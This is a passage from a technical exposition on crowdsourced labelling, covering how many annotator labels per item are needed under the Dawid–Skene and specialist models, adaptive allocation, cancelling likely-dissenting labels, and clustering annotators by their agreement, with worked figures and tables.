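| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 27 | 86 |
| 20% | 56 | 356 |
| 10% | 113 | 1,435 |
| 5% | 228 | 5,752 |

### One number for the quality of a crowd

Most crowds don't divide into experts and guessers. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) describe any crowd by a single number, the average of (2p−1)² over the pool. They call it the collective quality, q, but it is κ below because q is also the usual symbol for an accuracy in the specialization model. κ is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if everyone is perfect. In the running example, κ is 0.586 for easy items and 0.154 for hard ones.

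When annotators' accuracies are known, the collective quality κ, the average of (2p−1)² over the pool, determines the exponent to within a factor of two. For any annotator, b(p) = √(1 − (2p−1)²) is at least 1 − (2p−1)², because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the number. Averaging over the pool gives B ≥ 1 − κ. Because the square root is concave, B is also at most √(1−κ). The exponent −ln B therefore lies between −½ ln(1−κ) and −ln(1−κ). For a given κ, it is smallest when everyone is equally accurate and largest when some annotators are perfect and the rest guess.

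When κ is small, both limits are proportional to κ, and the number of labels needed is proportional to ln(1/ε)/κ. For the hard items, the limits correspond to 56 and 28 labels, and the actual number is 50.

Majority vote needs roughly 2 ln(1/ε)/μ² labels, where μ is the average margin, the mean of 2p−1. If no annotator is worse than a coin flip, knowing κ only narrows μ to between κ and √κ, so the number of labels can grow like 1/κ or like 1/κ². Karger and colleagues prove that majority vote does need a number of labels proportional to 1/κ² in the worst case.

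The estimated κ was about 0.175 for a crowd of 28 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each answered 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third. Many different crowds can have this κ but need very different numbers of labels. The table compares two extremes, again for a 1% error.

| Crowd with κ = 0.175 | Known accuracies | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is 70.9% accurate | 48 | 48 |
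| 17.5% are perfect, the rest guess | 24 | 297 |

A buyer who knows the annotators' accuracies can plan for 48 labels per item, however skill is distributed among them. With majority vote, the number needed for the same estimate of κ could be anywhere from 48 to 297, depending on that distribution.

#### Reaching this rate without knowing the accuracies

The calculations so far require the buyer to know how accurate each annotator is. Karger and colleagues show that the buyer can achieve the rate ln(1/ε)/κ without knowing this, as long as each annotator labels enough items. They use the Dawid–Skene model, in which each annotator has a single accuracy. This model also correctly describes annotators when all the items have the same type.

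Their method assigns items to annotators at random, with the same number of labels for every item and the same number of items for every annotator. It then alternates between scoring items and scoring annotators. An item's score is the sum of its labels, weighted by how reliable each annotator seems to be. An annotator's score adds up how well their labels agree with the current item scores. When the method judges an annotator's reliability for one item, it leaves out that item so that the annotator's label doesn't affect its own weight.

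If there are enough items and each annotator labels at least 1 + 1/κ items, (32/κ) ln(2/ε) labels per item are sufficient for a target error of ε. If κ is at most 2/3, no method can reach that target for every crowd of quality κ with fewer than (1/(2κ)) ln(1/(2ε)) labels per item. The proof of this lower bound uses the perfect-or-guessing crowd, where even a buyer who knows every annotator's accuracy has an error of ½(1−κ)ⁿ from n labels per item.

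The two results have the same rate, but their constants differ widely. For κ = 0.1 and a 1% error, the lower bound is 20 labels and the guarantee is about 1,700. The rate is therefore useful for comparing crowds, but the guarantee is not suitable for setting a budget.

How much the buyer can learn about an annotator depends on r, the number of items each annotator labels. Karger and colleagues' guarantee for any r above 1 is

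(24 + 8/((r−1)κ)) × ln(2/ε)/κ.

With κ = 0.1, increasing the number of items per annotator from 2 to 11 reduces the first factor from 104 to 32, but increasing it from 11 to 101 reduces the factor only to 24.8. If each annotator labels just a few items, the second term dominates and the number of labels needed grows like 1/κ², as it does for majority vote.

The method also needs a minimum amount of data to be worth using. The theoretical threshold is (n−1)(r−1)κ² = 1, and below it, further rounds of estimation made the results worse. In a simulation with κ = 0.3 and n = r, the predicted threshold was 4.3 labels per item, and the method began to beat majority vote at 5. In the colour experiment, the predicted threshold was about 5 labels, and the method began to beat majority vote at around 8.

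To choose n, the buyer also needs to know κ. Karger and colleagues suggest first assuming that κ is 1/2 and collecting two separate sets of labels for all the items. If the combined labels from the two sets agree on at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of the items, the buyer stops. Otherwise the buyer halves the assumed κ and tries again. This costs only a constant factor more than if the buyer had known κ from the start.

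#### Deciding who labels what along the way

A buyer can fix the number of labels per item in advance, or look at the answers as they come in and send more annotators to the items still in doubt. Karger and colleagues prove that, for the worst crowd of a given quality, the second method cannot improve the rate ln(1/ε)/κ. Their result assumes that the buyer does not know the annotators beforehand and that each one leaves after one batch of work, so the buyer cannot send more items to those who turn out to be good.

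Adapting can help a great deal with some crowds, including the perfect-or-guessing crowd. A buyer could split 10,000 items into groups of 100 and give each new annotator a whole group. As soon as two annotators agree on all 100 items, the buyer accepts their answers and moves on to the next group. Two guessers would agree on all 100 with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the pair is almost certainly perfect.

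If 10% of annotators are perfect, it takes an average of 20 arrivals to find two of them. With a budget of 30 labels per item, Karger and colleagues' bound gives an error of about 0.13%, while no plan fixed in advance could get below 2.1%. But the scheme depends on perfect annotators, because if even the best make occasional mistakes, two of them will rarely agree on every item in a large group.

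### When there are many types of specialist

In Kim and Chung's version of the specialization model, annotators have accuracy p on items of their own type and a lower accuracy q on all the others. The d types are equally common. Every item type then has the same exponent, because for any item a share 1/d of the pool matches it:

B = (b(p) + (d−1) × b(q))/d.

Kim and Chung give simpler formulas for the number of labels: 2 ln(1/ε)/κ for known types and 2 ln(1/ε)/μ² for majority vote. They derive the first from Hoeffding's inequality, weighting each vote by 2p−1 or 2q−1 instead of the log-odds. They assume that exactly 1/d of the labels come from matched annotators, as a quota would ensure. The same number of labels is enough when annotators are drawn at random and the maximum-likelihood rule is used, since B is at most √(1−κ), which is at most exp(−κ/2). The simpler formula is somewhat less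 accurate. With ten types, p = 90% and q = 50%, it gives 144 labels for a 1% error, while B gives 113.

The effect of increasing the number of types, d, depends on whether unmatched annotators do better than chance. If q = 50%, they don't, and only matched annotators provide information. This is the same as the crowd of experts and guessers with δ = 1/d, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to d with known types and to d² with majority vote. If q is a constant above 50%, ln(1/ε)/(−ln b(q)) labels are enough for any number of types, even if all the labels come from unmatched annotators.

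The table shows both cases for p = 90% and a 1% error.

| Number of types, d | q = 50%, known types | q = 50%, majority vote | q = 60%, known types | q = 60%, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 53 | 20 | 33 |
| 5 | 56 | 356 | 46 | 86 |
| 10 | 113 | 1,435 | 77 | 132 |
| 100 | 1,149 | about 144,000 | 190 | 213 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 226 | 226 |

With many types and q = 60%, majority vote loses little, because nearly every annotator has the same 60% accuracy. Discarding the labels of unmatched annotators would then be a mistake. Kim and Chung show this for an earlier method by Shah and Yu, which finds the group that matches an item and ignores everyone else. The number of labels its guarantee requires grows with the number of types, d, even when q is above 50%, because the method discards a share (d−1)/d of the labels.

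For q = 50%, Kim and colleagues' general lower bound proves that the number of labels per item must grow in proportion to the number of types, d, but only when the target error is very strict relative to d. A direct argument covers the other cases. With probability (1−1/d)ⁿ, a group of n annotators includes no matched annotator, and its labels are pure noise. The error is therefore at least ½(1−1/d)ⁿ, whatever the accuracy p of matched annotators. With 100 types, a 1% error requires at least 390 labels per item.

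When q is above 50%, the number of labels needed levels off only once there are many types. In the table, the number at q = 60% rises from 20 labels with 2 types to 190 with 100 types. It begins to level off when the unmatched annotators together contribute as much information as the matched ones, that is, when (d−1)(1 − b(q)) is about equal to 1 − b(p). For p = 90% and q = 60%, this takes about 20 types. For q = 51% it takes about 2,000, so in a crowd with only ten types, annotators who are right 51% of the time outside their own field are hardly more useful than guessers.

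## How the mix of item types changes the answer

The numbers so far apply to one item type at a time. With known annotator types, the bound gives 10 labels for an easy item and 50 for a hard one. A real dataset mixes the two, and the buyer often has to choose a single n without knowing which items are hard. The target error is also usually an average over the whole dataset, not a limit for each item type.

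### Two theorems about a mixed dataset

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems for this situation, one giving a number of labels that is always enough and the other a number that is always too few. Both use B(t), the Bhattacharyya coefficient on items of type t, averaged over the annotators in the pool. In the running example, B(easy) = 0.631 and B(hard) = 0.911.

The achievability theorem uses the exponent of the hardest item type:

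γ₁ = −ln(the largest B(t) over all item types t).

If every item gets at least ln(1/ε)/γ₁ labels, the maximum-likelihood rule has an expected error of at most ε, for any target ε up to 1/2. In the running example, γ₁ = −ln 0.911 = 0.0935, so 50 labels per item are enough for a 1% error. The shares of the item types don't affect this bound, because the proof averages B(t)ⁿ over the types and then replaces every term with the largest one. This keeps the bound valid but treats easy items as if they were hard.

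The impossibility theorem applies to targets up to 1/8. No method of combining the labels can guarantee an expected error of ε or less if

γ₂n + Γ√n < ln(1/(4ε)).

Here n is the average number of labels per item. The other two symbols are:

- γ₂ = −ln(the sum over t of μ(t) × B(t)), which is the exponent for the average of B(t) over the items.
- Γ = ln(Q/(1−Q)), where Q is the highest accuracy anywhere in the accuracy matrix. This is the largest weight that any label can have in the maximum-likelihood vote.

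The theorem also covers plans that give some items more labels than others, provided that the buyer doesn't use the items' types to decide.

An average is never larger than the largest value, so γ₂ is at least as large as γ₁. The two are equal when B(t) is the same for every item type, as in Kim and Chung's version of the model. Item types with the same average accuracy can still have different values of B(t), because B(t) also depends on how much the annotators differ.

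The athlete photographs are close to equally difficult. If the four groups of annotators are equally common, γ₁ is 0.100, set by the football photographs, and γ₂ is 0.119. Dividing ln(1/ε) by γ₁ and γ₂ gives about 46 and 39 labels for a 1% error. In the running example, γ₂ is 0.376, four times γ₁, and the same division gives 50 and 13 labels.

### What the impossibility theorem excludes

For a 1% target, the theorem excludes only values of n below about 0.95, so it does not establish those 13 labels as a minimum. This is because the theorem also contains the term Γ√n. The highest accuracy in the running example is 95%, so Γ = ln 19 = 2.94. With one label per item, the left-hand side is 0.38 + 2.94 = 3.32, which already exceeds the right-hand side, ln 25 = 3.22.

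So it doesn't rule out a 1% error with one label per item, even though single labels are wrong 16.8% of the time. If the buyer knows all the types and gives every item the same number of labels, the exact minimum is 15 labels per item.

The term Γ√n comes from the tilting argument for a fixed group of annotators. The lower bound in that argument includes a penalty that depends on the annotators' weights, and Kim and colleagues simplify the penalty by giving every label the largest weight in the matrix. On the hard items, the root-mean-square weight is 0.96, about a third of Γ. In the running example, γ₂n overtakes Γ√n only at 62 labels per item, which corresponds to a target error of about 2 in 10²¹. If any type of annotator is perfect on any type of item, Γ is infinite and the theorem excludes nothing.

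The theorem is useful for describing orders of growth, which is how Kim and colleagues use it. Suppose that γ₁ and γ₂ stay within a constant factor of each other and that all accuracies stay below a fixed limit that is less than 100%. If ln(1/ε) is at least of the order of 1/γ₁, the number of labels needed is ln(1/ε)/γ₁, up to a constant factor. If ln(1/ε) is smaller than that, the lower bound grows only like the square of ln(1/ε), and the two theorems no longer match.

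### Where the gap between γ₁ and γ₂ comes from

Both proofs work with the average of B(t)ⁿ over the item types. To reach γ₂, Kim and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the nth powers is at least the nth power of the average. The two are equal for n = 1, but they soon move apart:

| Labels per item | Average of B(t)ⁿ | nth power of the average |
|---|---|---|
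| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| 33 | 0.91% | 4 in a million |
| 50 | 0.19% | 7 in a billion |

The right-hand column is for a dataset where every item has the same intermediate difficulty, with B = 0.687. In the actual mixture, the easy items soon contribute almost nothing to the average as labels are added, so the average then shrinks at the slower rate of the hard items. With 10 labels, the hard items already account for nine tenths of the value in the middle column.

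A different step avoids this loss. It is not part of Kim and colleagues' proof, but it takes only one line. All the terms in the average are positive, so dropping every term except that of the hardest type can only make it smaller:

average of B(t)ⁿ ≥ μ(hard) × B(hard)ⁿ = exp(−γ₁n − ln(1/μ(hard))).

The rest of the proof works as before, and a target of ε is impossible if

γ₁n + Γ√n + ln(1/μ(hard)) < ln(1/(4ε)).

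This replaces γ₂ with γ₁ and adds one term, ln(1/μ(hard)), which is 1.61 when 20% of the items are hard. If the mix of items and the accuracies are fixed, this term stays constant as γ₁n grows. The impossibility result then has the same exponent as the achievability theorem, so γ₁ is the true exponent for a mixed dataset.

The improvement matters only for strict targets. At a target of one in a million, the original theorem rules out 9 or fewer labels per item, and the new version rules out 11 or fewer. Replacing Γ with 1.73, the largest weight on a hard item, raises this to 24. At a target of 1%, none of these versions rules out even one label per item.

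This argument holds only if the share of the hardest type stays fixed. If that type becomes rarer as the target gets stricter, ln(1/μ(hard)) can grow as fast as γ₁n. A type can also be so rare that the buyer can get every item of that type wrong and still meet the target. Suppose that 0.5% of the items are so unclear that every annotator guesses, while the rest are easy and hard in the usual proportions. For the unclear items B = 1, so γ₁ = 0 and the achievability theorem gives no finite number of labels. But the buyer can still achieve a 1% average error, because even if every unclear item counts as an error, the bound for the rest gives 40 labels per item.

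### What an average target costs

For an actual budget, the buyer can skip both exponents and use the average itself. In the running example, the bound on the expected error with n labels per item is

0.8 × 0.631ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.911ⁿ,

which falls below 1% at 33 labels. The easy items contribute practically nothing by then, so the hard items, at 20% of the dataset, can have an error of up to 5%. If the buyer wants the hard items to reach 1% themselves, the number rises to 50. The difference of 17 labels is ln(1/μ(hard))/γ₁, the same cost that appeared in the lower bound.

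The number of labels needed per item therefore depends on how common the hard items are, which the achievability theorem does not include. If hard items made up 2% of the dataset, 13 labels per item would be enough, but if they made up 80%, it would take 47.

Giving every item 33 labels is wasteful, because easy items need only about a third of that. If a buyer can recognise the hard items in advance, the plan that achieves a 1% average error with the fewest labels uses 11 on each easy item and 40 on each hard one, an average of 16.8 per item. For 10,000 items, that is 168,000 labels instead of 330,000.

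| Plan | Labels per easy item | Labels per hard item | Average labels | Bound on easy error | Bound on hard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same n, 1% on average | 33 | 33 | 33 | below 0.0001% | 4.6% |
| Same n, 1% on each type | 50 | 50 | 50 | below 0.0001% | 0.9% |
| Types known, 1% on average | 11 | 40 | 16.8 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Types known, 1% on each type | 10 | 50 | 18 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The plan that uses the fewest labels still leaves a higher error rate on the hard items. An extra label on an item of type t lowers the bound on its error by roughly γ(t) times the current bound, where γ(t) = −ln B(t). At the best allocation, an extra label lowers the bound by the same amount for every type, so the error on each type is inversely proportional to γ(t). Since γ(t) is about five times as large for easy items as for hard ones, the hard items have about five times the error rate, ignoring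 rounding.

If the buyer knows each item's type, keeping the error at 1% on every type takes only 1.2 more labels per item than keeping the average error at 1%. The difference is 17 labels per item if every item must get the same number. So a buyer who cares about the hard items, perhaps because they are the unusual medical scans, gains the most from recognising them.

The gain depends on how reliably the buyer can tell hard items from easy ones. If the buyer mistook a tenth of the hard items for easy ones and gave them 11 labels each, the bound on the overall error would rise from 0.98% to 1.64%, even if the buyer later discovered the mistake and weighted the labels correctly. If an item's type isn't obvious, a clustering algorithm may be able to find it.

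### Letting disagreement decide where the labels go

A buyer who knows nothing about the items in advance can use the first few labels to judge which ones are likely to be hard. In the running example, two random annotators disagree on 21% of the easy items and 46% of the hard ones. The buyer could therefore collect a few labels for every item and pay for more only where annotators disagree.

Stopping as soon as the first three annotators agree would be too early. All three are wrong on 0.2% of the easy items and 4.7% of the hard ones, which gives a 1.07% error rate across the dataset even if every other item is labeled correctly. When three annotators agree on a hard item, they are wrong 15% of the time.

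A stricter rule is to keep asking new annotators until one answer leads by six votes. On a hard item, each vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by 0.64/0.36, so a six-vote lead gives odds of about 32 to one. The rule takes an average of 8 labels on an easy item and 20 on a hard one, or 10.3 per item overall, with an error of 0.6%. Majority vote with the same n for every item needs 33 labels per item to reach 1%, so the stricter rule saves the buyer more than two thirds of the labels, without requiring the type of any item or annotator to be known. (The figure of 33 is an exact count for unknown types, and matches the earlier bound for known types only by coincidence.)

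#### How much adaptive collection can save

This seems to conflict with Karger and colleagues' result that, for the worst crowd of a given quality, choosing assignments as labels come in cannot improve the rate. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, attribute that result to the assumption that all items are equally difficult. When they drop the assumption, they find a substantial gain from adaptive assignment.

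In their model, an item can be ambiguous even to a perfect annotator, who sees it as a +1 with some probability s. The clarity of the item is λ = (2s−1)², which is 1 if all perfect annotators agree and 0 if they split evenly. The true answer is the one that most of the crowd would give. Like the usual difficulty scores, this can't represent specialists who keep their advantage on hard items. In exchange, it leads to simple formulas. With κ again the collective quality of the crowd, the number of labels per item for a target error ε is, up to constant factors,

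- ln(1/ε)/(κ × λmin) if the buyer fixes all assignments in advance, where λmin is the clarity of the hardest items, and
- ln(1/ε)/(κ × λ̄) if the buyer can adapt, where λ̄ is the harmonic mean of the items' clarity, that is, 1 divided by the average of 1/λ.

The formula for fixed assignments resembles the achievability theorem, in which the hardest type determines the rate for all items. The harmonic mean also appears when the buyer knows the item types and wants the same error on each. An item of type t then needs ln(1/ε)/γ(t) labels, so the average number of labels depends on the average of 1/γ(t). Adaptive collection therefore needs a number of labels within a constant factor of what the buyer would need if they knew each item's difficulty from the start.

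In one of Khetan and Oh's examples, half the items are completely clear (λ = 1) and half have λ = 1/4. The average of 1/λ is 2.5, so an adaptive buyer needs 2.5 times as many labels as for a dataset of clear items. According to the formulas, a buyer who fixes the assignments in advance needs four times as many as for clear items.

Their method works in rounds. The first round collects a small number of labels per item, enough to settle the clearest items. An algorithm related to Karger and colleagues' gives each item a score whose sign is the estimated answer and whose size shows how certain that answer is. The buyer accepts the answers whose scores are far enough from zero and sends the remaining, less clear items to new annotators. Each later round collects at least twice as many labels per item as the one before. In the last round, every remaining item gets the answer given by the sign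 of its score.

Khetan and Oh simulated 1,800 items and a crowd in which 30% of annotators were perfect and the rest guessed. A third of the items had clarity λ = 1, a third 1/4 and a third 1/16. A fixed plan needed 360 labels per item to reach an error of 0.2%, and the adaptive method needed about 180. The formulas predict that the adaptive method would need 7/16 as many labels as the fixed plan, or about 158 per item. If a buyer knew each item's clarity and allocated labels accordingly, with an average of 180 per item, the clearest items would get about 26 each and the least clear about 411.

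The advantage was larger in a second simulation, where three quarters of the items were completely clear. The predicted ratio was 13/64, or about one fifth. A fixed plan wastes more labels on clear items when fewer items are hard.

The proof requires more information than a buyer usually has. The method needs the approximate distribution of difficulty and some statistics about the crowd in advance, and the guarantee assumes an oracle that reveals the average clarity of the remaining items in each round. The simulations estimated this average from the labels instead. They also reused earlier labels in the final round, which the proof does not allow for. The constants in the guarantee are so large that, for the first simulation, it would require more than 3,000 labels per item to ensure the error that the method reached with 180.

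#### Cancelling labels that are probably unnecessary

*Minority Reports* (Liao and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) instead considers a buyer who plans to collect many labels per item, then cancels some before annotators produce them. The main dataset consists of yes-or-no questions about details cut from street scenes, such as whether an object is a person or a poster. A professional labelling platform had collected about 1.04 million labels on 196,446 questions, an average of just over five each.

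A "minority report" is a label that disagrees with the majority vote on its question. Liao and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts the risk of a minority report from the image, the annotator and the kind of question. The odds were about 20 times the usual level for some images and about 54 times for the least reliable annotators.

The policy cancels a planned label if the predicted risk is high, but protects questions whose answer is still in doubt. A question keeps all its planned labels while it has fewer than three yes-or-no votes or more than 20% of its votes are in the minority. With three or four votes, a single dissenting vote protects it. The policy never cancels a label from a new annotator. It updates the risk model every hour with new labels.

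The paper's theory shows why cancelling labels can help. Suppose the policy cancels a share r of the labels and those that remain have accuracy p. The error of majority vote with n planned labels is then at most Bⁿ, where

B = r + (1−r) × b(p).

This is the same formula as for a crowd in which a share r of the annotators guess, because a cancelled label and a guess are equally uninformative. But the buyer doesn't pay for a cancelled label. For example, suppose labels are 80% accurate on average, and the policy cancels the fifth of them that would have been 60% accurate. The remaining labels are 85% accurate on average. For a 1% error, the bound then gives 18 planned labels, compared with 21 without cancelling, and the buyer pays for about 14 of the 18.

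Liao and colleagues tested the policy by replaying the recorded labels without those it would have cancelled. They measured quality by comparing the new majority votes with the original ones. Because most answers were "no", they also used the F₁ score, which accounts for both missed and false "yes" answers and is 1 for perfect agreement. Cancelling 22% of the labels gave an F₁ of 0.998 and saved about 58 hours of work. Cancelling 35% gave an F₁ of 0.997, saved about 92 hours, and left more than 99.9% of the majority votes unchanged. Removing the same share of labels at random always gave a lower F₁.

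Protecting questions in doubt seems to matter. An earlier version of the policy could cancel labels on any question that already had one label. When it cancelled 22% of labels, it changed 0.9% of the majority votes, compared with less than 0.1% for the later version. It changed 3.6% when it cancelled 61%.

These figures measure agreement with the original majority vote, which may be wrong. Liao and colleagues treat that vote as the reference because it is the label the buyer would otherwise have used, and they acknowledge that dissenting labels can contain useful information. A policy that cancels likely dissent would preserve most of that vote's errors, which would score as successes under this measure. It could also cancel a specialist's label that would have corrected one of those errors.

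## Finding the types from the labels themselves

When a specialist disagrees with two generalists, a buyer who looks only at that item cannot tell whether the specialist knows better or made a mistake. Over hundreds of items, the buyer can measure patterns of agreement between annotators without knowing any true answers, and those patterns can reveal which annotators are specialists.

### What agreement reveals

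Two annotators agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies on it are p and p′, they agree with probability

pp′ + (1−p)(1−p′) = ½ + ½(2p−1)(2p′−1).

Someone who guesses therefore agrees with everyone half the time, and two annotators agree often only if they are good at the same items. Over the whole dataset, annotators of types a and b agree at a rate of ½ + ½Φ(a,b), where

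Φ(a,b) = the sum over t of μ(t) × (2Q(t,a)−1) × (2Q(t,b)−1).

In Shah and Yu's model, annotators guess on items outside their own type. Φ is (2p−1)²/d for two annotators of the same type and 0 for two of different types. With four types and 90% accuracy, same-type pairs agree on 58% of the items and other pairs on 50%. The gap is narrow because two annotators of the same type both guess on three quarters of the items.

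If annotators have accuracy q outside their own type, the gap is 2(p−q)²/d, so halving p−q cuts the gap to a quarter. The random variation in an agreement rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared items. The buyer therefore needs 16 times as many shared items to see the smaller gap equally clearly.

Kim and colleagues assume that annotators of the same type always agree more often than annotators of different types. In their notation, the smallest Φ(a,a) must be larger than the largest Φ(a,b) for two different types. Their athlete data meet this condition, with agreement rates of at least 57% within a type and at most 52% between types. The running example does not:

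| Pair of annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two specialists | 87% |
| A specialist and a generalist | 76% |
| Two generalists | 70% |

Generalists agree with specialists more than with one another, because specialists are right more often. Specialists agree with one another most often, so a buyer might find them by looking for pairs that agree more than about 80% of the time. But the guarantees below do not cover this case. They are better suited to crowds whose members know different things than to crowds in which some members know more than others.

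### Comparing annotators in pairs

In Shah and Yu's two-stage algorithm, the buyer first picks some items at random and has every annotator label all of them. The algorithm then goes through the annotators one at a time. Each annotator joins an existing group if they agree with every member on more than a threshold share of the items, and otherwise starts a new group. The threshold is halfway between the two expected agreement rates, or 54% in the example with four types.

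In the second stage, the buyer sends each remaining item to the same number of annotators from every group. The group whose type matches the item should be nearly unanimous, while the others should split about evenly. The algorithm picks the group with the most one-sided vote and uses its majority answer.

Shah and Yu prove that this reaches a target error of ε with at most

16d/(2p−1)² × ln(6d/ε)

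labels per item, if there are far more items than annotators. Three things can go wrong: the algorithm may sort someone into the wrong group, the crowd may contain too few annotators of some type, or a group of guessers may happen to be more one-sided than the matched group. The proof chooses the number of labels so that these risks together add up to no more than ε.

The result mattered because earlier proofs that an algorithm could beat majority vote covered only models with a fixed ranking of annotators. The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to d, compared with d² for majority vote.

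#### How strong the guarantee is

With only a few types, this guarantee requires more labels than the one for majority vote. For four types, 90% accuracy and a 1% target, the formula gives about 778 labels per item, while the majority-vote bound is about 230 and a buyer who knows all the types needs 44. The new bound is lower than the majority-vote bound only when there are about 16 or more types.

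About half of the 778 labels are an allowance for the first stage. To ensure that everyone is sorted correctly, the proof requires at least 779 annotators to label about 5,700 items each, which comes to 4.5 million labels. These labels are collected only once, so the number per item depends on the size of the dataset. The theorem requires the number of items to be at least a constant times the cube of the number of annotators. The proof needs only enough items to keep the first stage within its allowance, about 11,500 here. With a million items, the first stage would add less than five labels per item, and the total would fall just below 400.

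The second stage also needs far fewer labels in practice than the proof uses. If the groups are already correct, 17 labels from each of the four groups, or 68 per item, give an error of about 0.9% by exact calculation. The proof uses 98 labels from each group because it requires every group's vote count to stay close to its expected value, but it would be enough for the matched group to be at least as one-sided as every other group.

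So with four types, the algorithm can beat majority vote if the dataset is large enough to offset the labels used in the first stage, although the guarantee doesn't show this. Majority vote needs 133 labels from randomly chosen annotators to reach the same target.

The exact counts also show that most of the 68 labels are needed to find out which group to believe. Once the annotators are in groups, a buyer who knows that a photograph shows a footballer can ask five people from the football group and get an error below 1%.

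### Sorting all the annotators at once

Comparing annotators in pairs is unreliable when they share few items. Suppose two annotators agree on 58% of items if they are the same type and 50% if they are not, and the method separates the two cases at 54%. With 200 shared items, about 13% of pairs are misclassified. An annotator compared with ten others of the same type will then probably fall below the threshold with at least one of them, so requiring a match with every member of a group tends to split one type into several groups.

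Kim and colleagues use the whole pattern of agreement instead. As before, all annotators label the same r random items. For each pair of annotators, the algorithm computes a similarity, which is the number of items on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. The expected similarity between an annotator of type a and one of type b is r × Φ(a,b).

The algorithm then looks for a table X that describes the groups, with a 1 for each pair of annotators in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. It scores a table by adding up (similarity − η) over all the pairs in the same group, where η is a cut-off. Grouping a pair together raises the score only if their similarity is above η.

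Trying every possible grouping would take far too long, so the algorithm solves an easier problem called a semidefinite program, which can be solved efficiently. It lets the entries of X take any value between 0 and 1, as long as X is positive semidefinite. Every valid grouping meets this condition, and the condition rules out contradictions such as putting A with B and B with C but not A with C. A final clustering step turns the solution into exactly d groups.

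Kim and colleagues prove that this almost certainly recovers the true groups if r is at least

C × (n/s)² × (ln n)² / (p_m − p_u)².

In this formula, n is the total number of annotators, s is the number in the smallest group, p_m is the smallest Φ within a type, p_u is the largest Φ between types, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Finding rare types requires more shared items. If one type makes up 5% of the annotators, the formula requires 25 times as many as for four equal groups with the same gap.

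The cut-off η must lie in the middle half of the range between r × p_u and r × p_m, but the buyer does not know these two values in advance. Kim and Chung estimate them from the two largest eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. For their real data, Kim and colleagues tried many cut-offs and kept the one that left the weakest links between groups. Neither method requires knowing any true answers.

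#### When the buyer knows the items' types

After the sorting stage, the buyer again sends each item to the same number of annotators from every group. If the buyer knows each item's type, the algorithm can test each group on each type. It measures how far one answer leads the other within the group on each item, then averages these leads over all items of that type. Groups with a small average lead are probably guessing, so the algorithm drops them for that type and takes a majority vote among the rest.

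Averaging over many items makes this test reliable even when each item has few labels. With three labels per item, the average lead is 1.5 votes for a group of guessers and 2.46 for a group with 90% accuracy. In their simulations, Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6 times the number of labels, which is 1.8 here. A group with 70% accuracy has an average lead of 1.74, so the algorithm would drop it along with the guessers and lose some useful information.

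The guarantee holds if each group either guesses or has an accuracy of at least ½ + δ on each type of item, and at least one group is better than guessing on every type. If a share f of the groups is better than guessing on the hardest type, ln(8/ε)/(δ²f) labels per item are enough. The buyer can be wrong about the types of up to a share ε/2 of the items. This guarantee matches the achievability bound for a buyer who knows everything, up to a constant factor.

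#### When the buyer does not know them

If the items' types are unknown, the algorithm must judge each item separately. It assumes that the group with the most one-sided vote is the matched group, as Shah and Yu do, but it keeps the other groups' labels. Labels from the chosen group have weight 1, and the rest have weight 1/√(d−1). With these weights, the d−1 other groups together add about as much random variation as the chosen group does alone, so they can contribute to the decision without obscuring the specialists' vote.

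This requires the matched group to be the most accurate on every type of item. The weights are a compromise because they do not depend on the accuracies. With four types, each outside label has a weight of 0.58, whether the outsiders are guessing or are nearly as accurate as the specialists.

Kim and Chung had earlier tried to do better by estimating p and q and using 2p−1 and 2q−1 as weights. In their simulations with three types, this worked as well as using the true values. They estimated a group's accuracy as the average share of its members who side with the majority. This estimate is too high when there are few labels, because when three people guess at random, an average of 75% of them side with the majority.

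The table compares the guarantees for four equally common types, 90% accuracy for matched annotators and a 1% error. Kim and colleagues prove their guarantees only for a sufficiently large number of types, so their rows illustrate the formulas but may not hold for four types.

| Labels per item from the bounds | Unmatched annotators guess | Unmatched annotators are 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| All types known | 44 | 38 |
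| Majority vote | 230 | 75 |
| Shah and Yu's algorithm | 778 | 972 |
| Kim and colleagues, item types unknown | 474 | 229 |
| Kim and colleagues, item types known | 167 | 668 |

The figure of 668 is so high because the formula treats every group the algorithm keeps as if it were no better than the worst one. At 60% accuracy, none of the three clustering algorithms has a better guarantee than majority vote.

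If unmatched annotators guess, the guarantee for unknown item types grows like d × ln(d/ε), where d is the number of types. The bound for a buyer who knows all the types grows like d × ln(1/ε), so not knowing them increases the number of labels by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of d. If unmatched annotators are better than guessing by a fixed margin, both numbers stay within a constant multiple of ln(1/ε), however many types there are.

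#### What the buyer must be able to do

All these algorithms require the buyer to know the number of types, d, or the accuracies that determine the agreement threshold. They also require every annotator to label the same items at the start and then stay available for more work, because the second stage sends each item to chosen members of every group. On a platform where people come and go, someone the buyer has identified as a football expert may leave before the second stage.

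Each group must also have enough people to supply the labels. If the algorithm needs 17 labels from each of four groups, the crowd must contain at least 68 people, and more if some types are rare.

### Tests on simulated and real labels

In simulations with 15,000 items, Kim and colleagues used 60 annotators of four equally common types. The 200 items that everyone labelled for the sorting stage added 12,000 labels, an average of 0.8 per item across all 15,000. The other items got 3 to 6 labels from each group, so each annotator labelled thousands of items.

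Shah and Yu's algorithm beat majority vote in one set of simulations, where annotators were at least 90% accurate on their own type and guessed on the rest, but majority vote did better when annotators could be up to 70% accurate outside their own type. The new algorithm for unknown item types did at least as well as both methods in each case. The algorithm for known item types came close to a maximum-likelihood rule that uses the true accuracies, and performed only slightly worse when a tenth of the item types were wrong.

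These simulations use labels that follow the model exactly, so the experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk are a harder test. Besides the athlete photographs, Kim and colleagues collected 500 scenes from Netflix titles and asked whether each title had come out after 2018. Each of 50 people labelled 400 scenes, so a scene had 40 labels on average. The table shows the share of correct labels.

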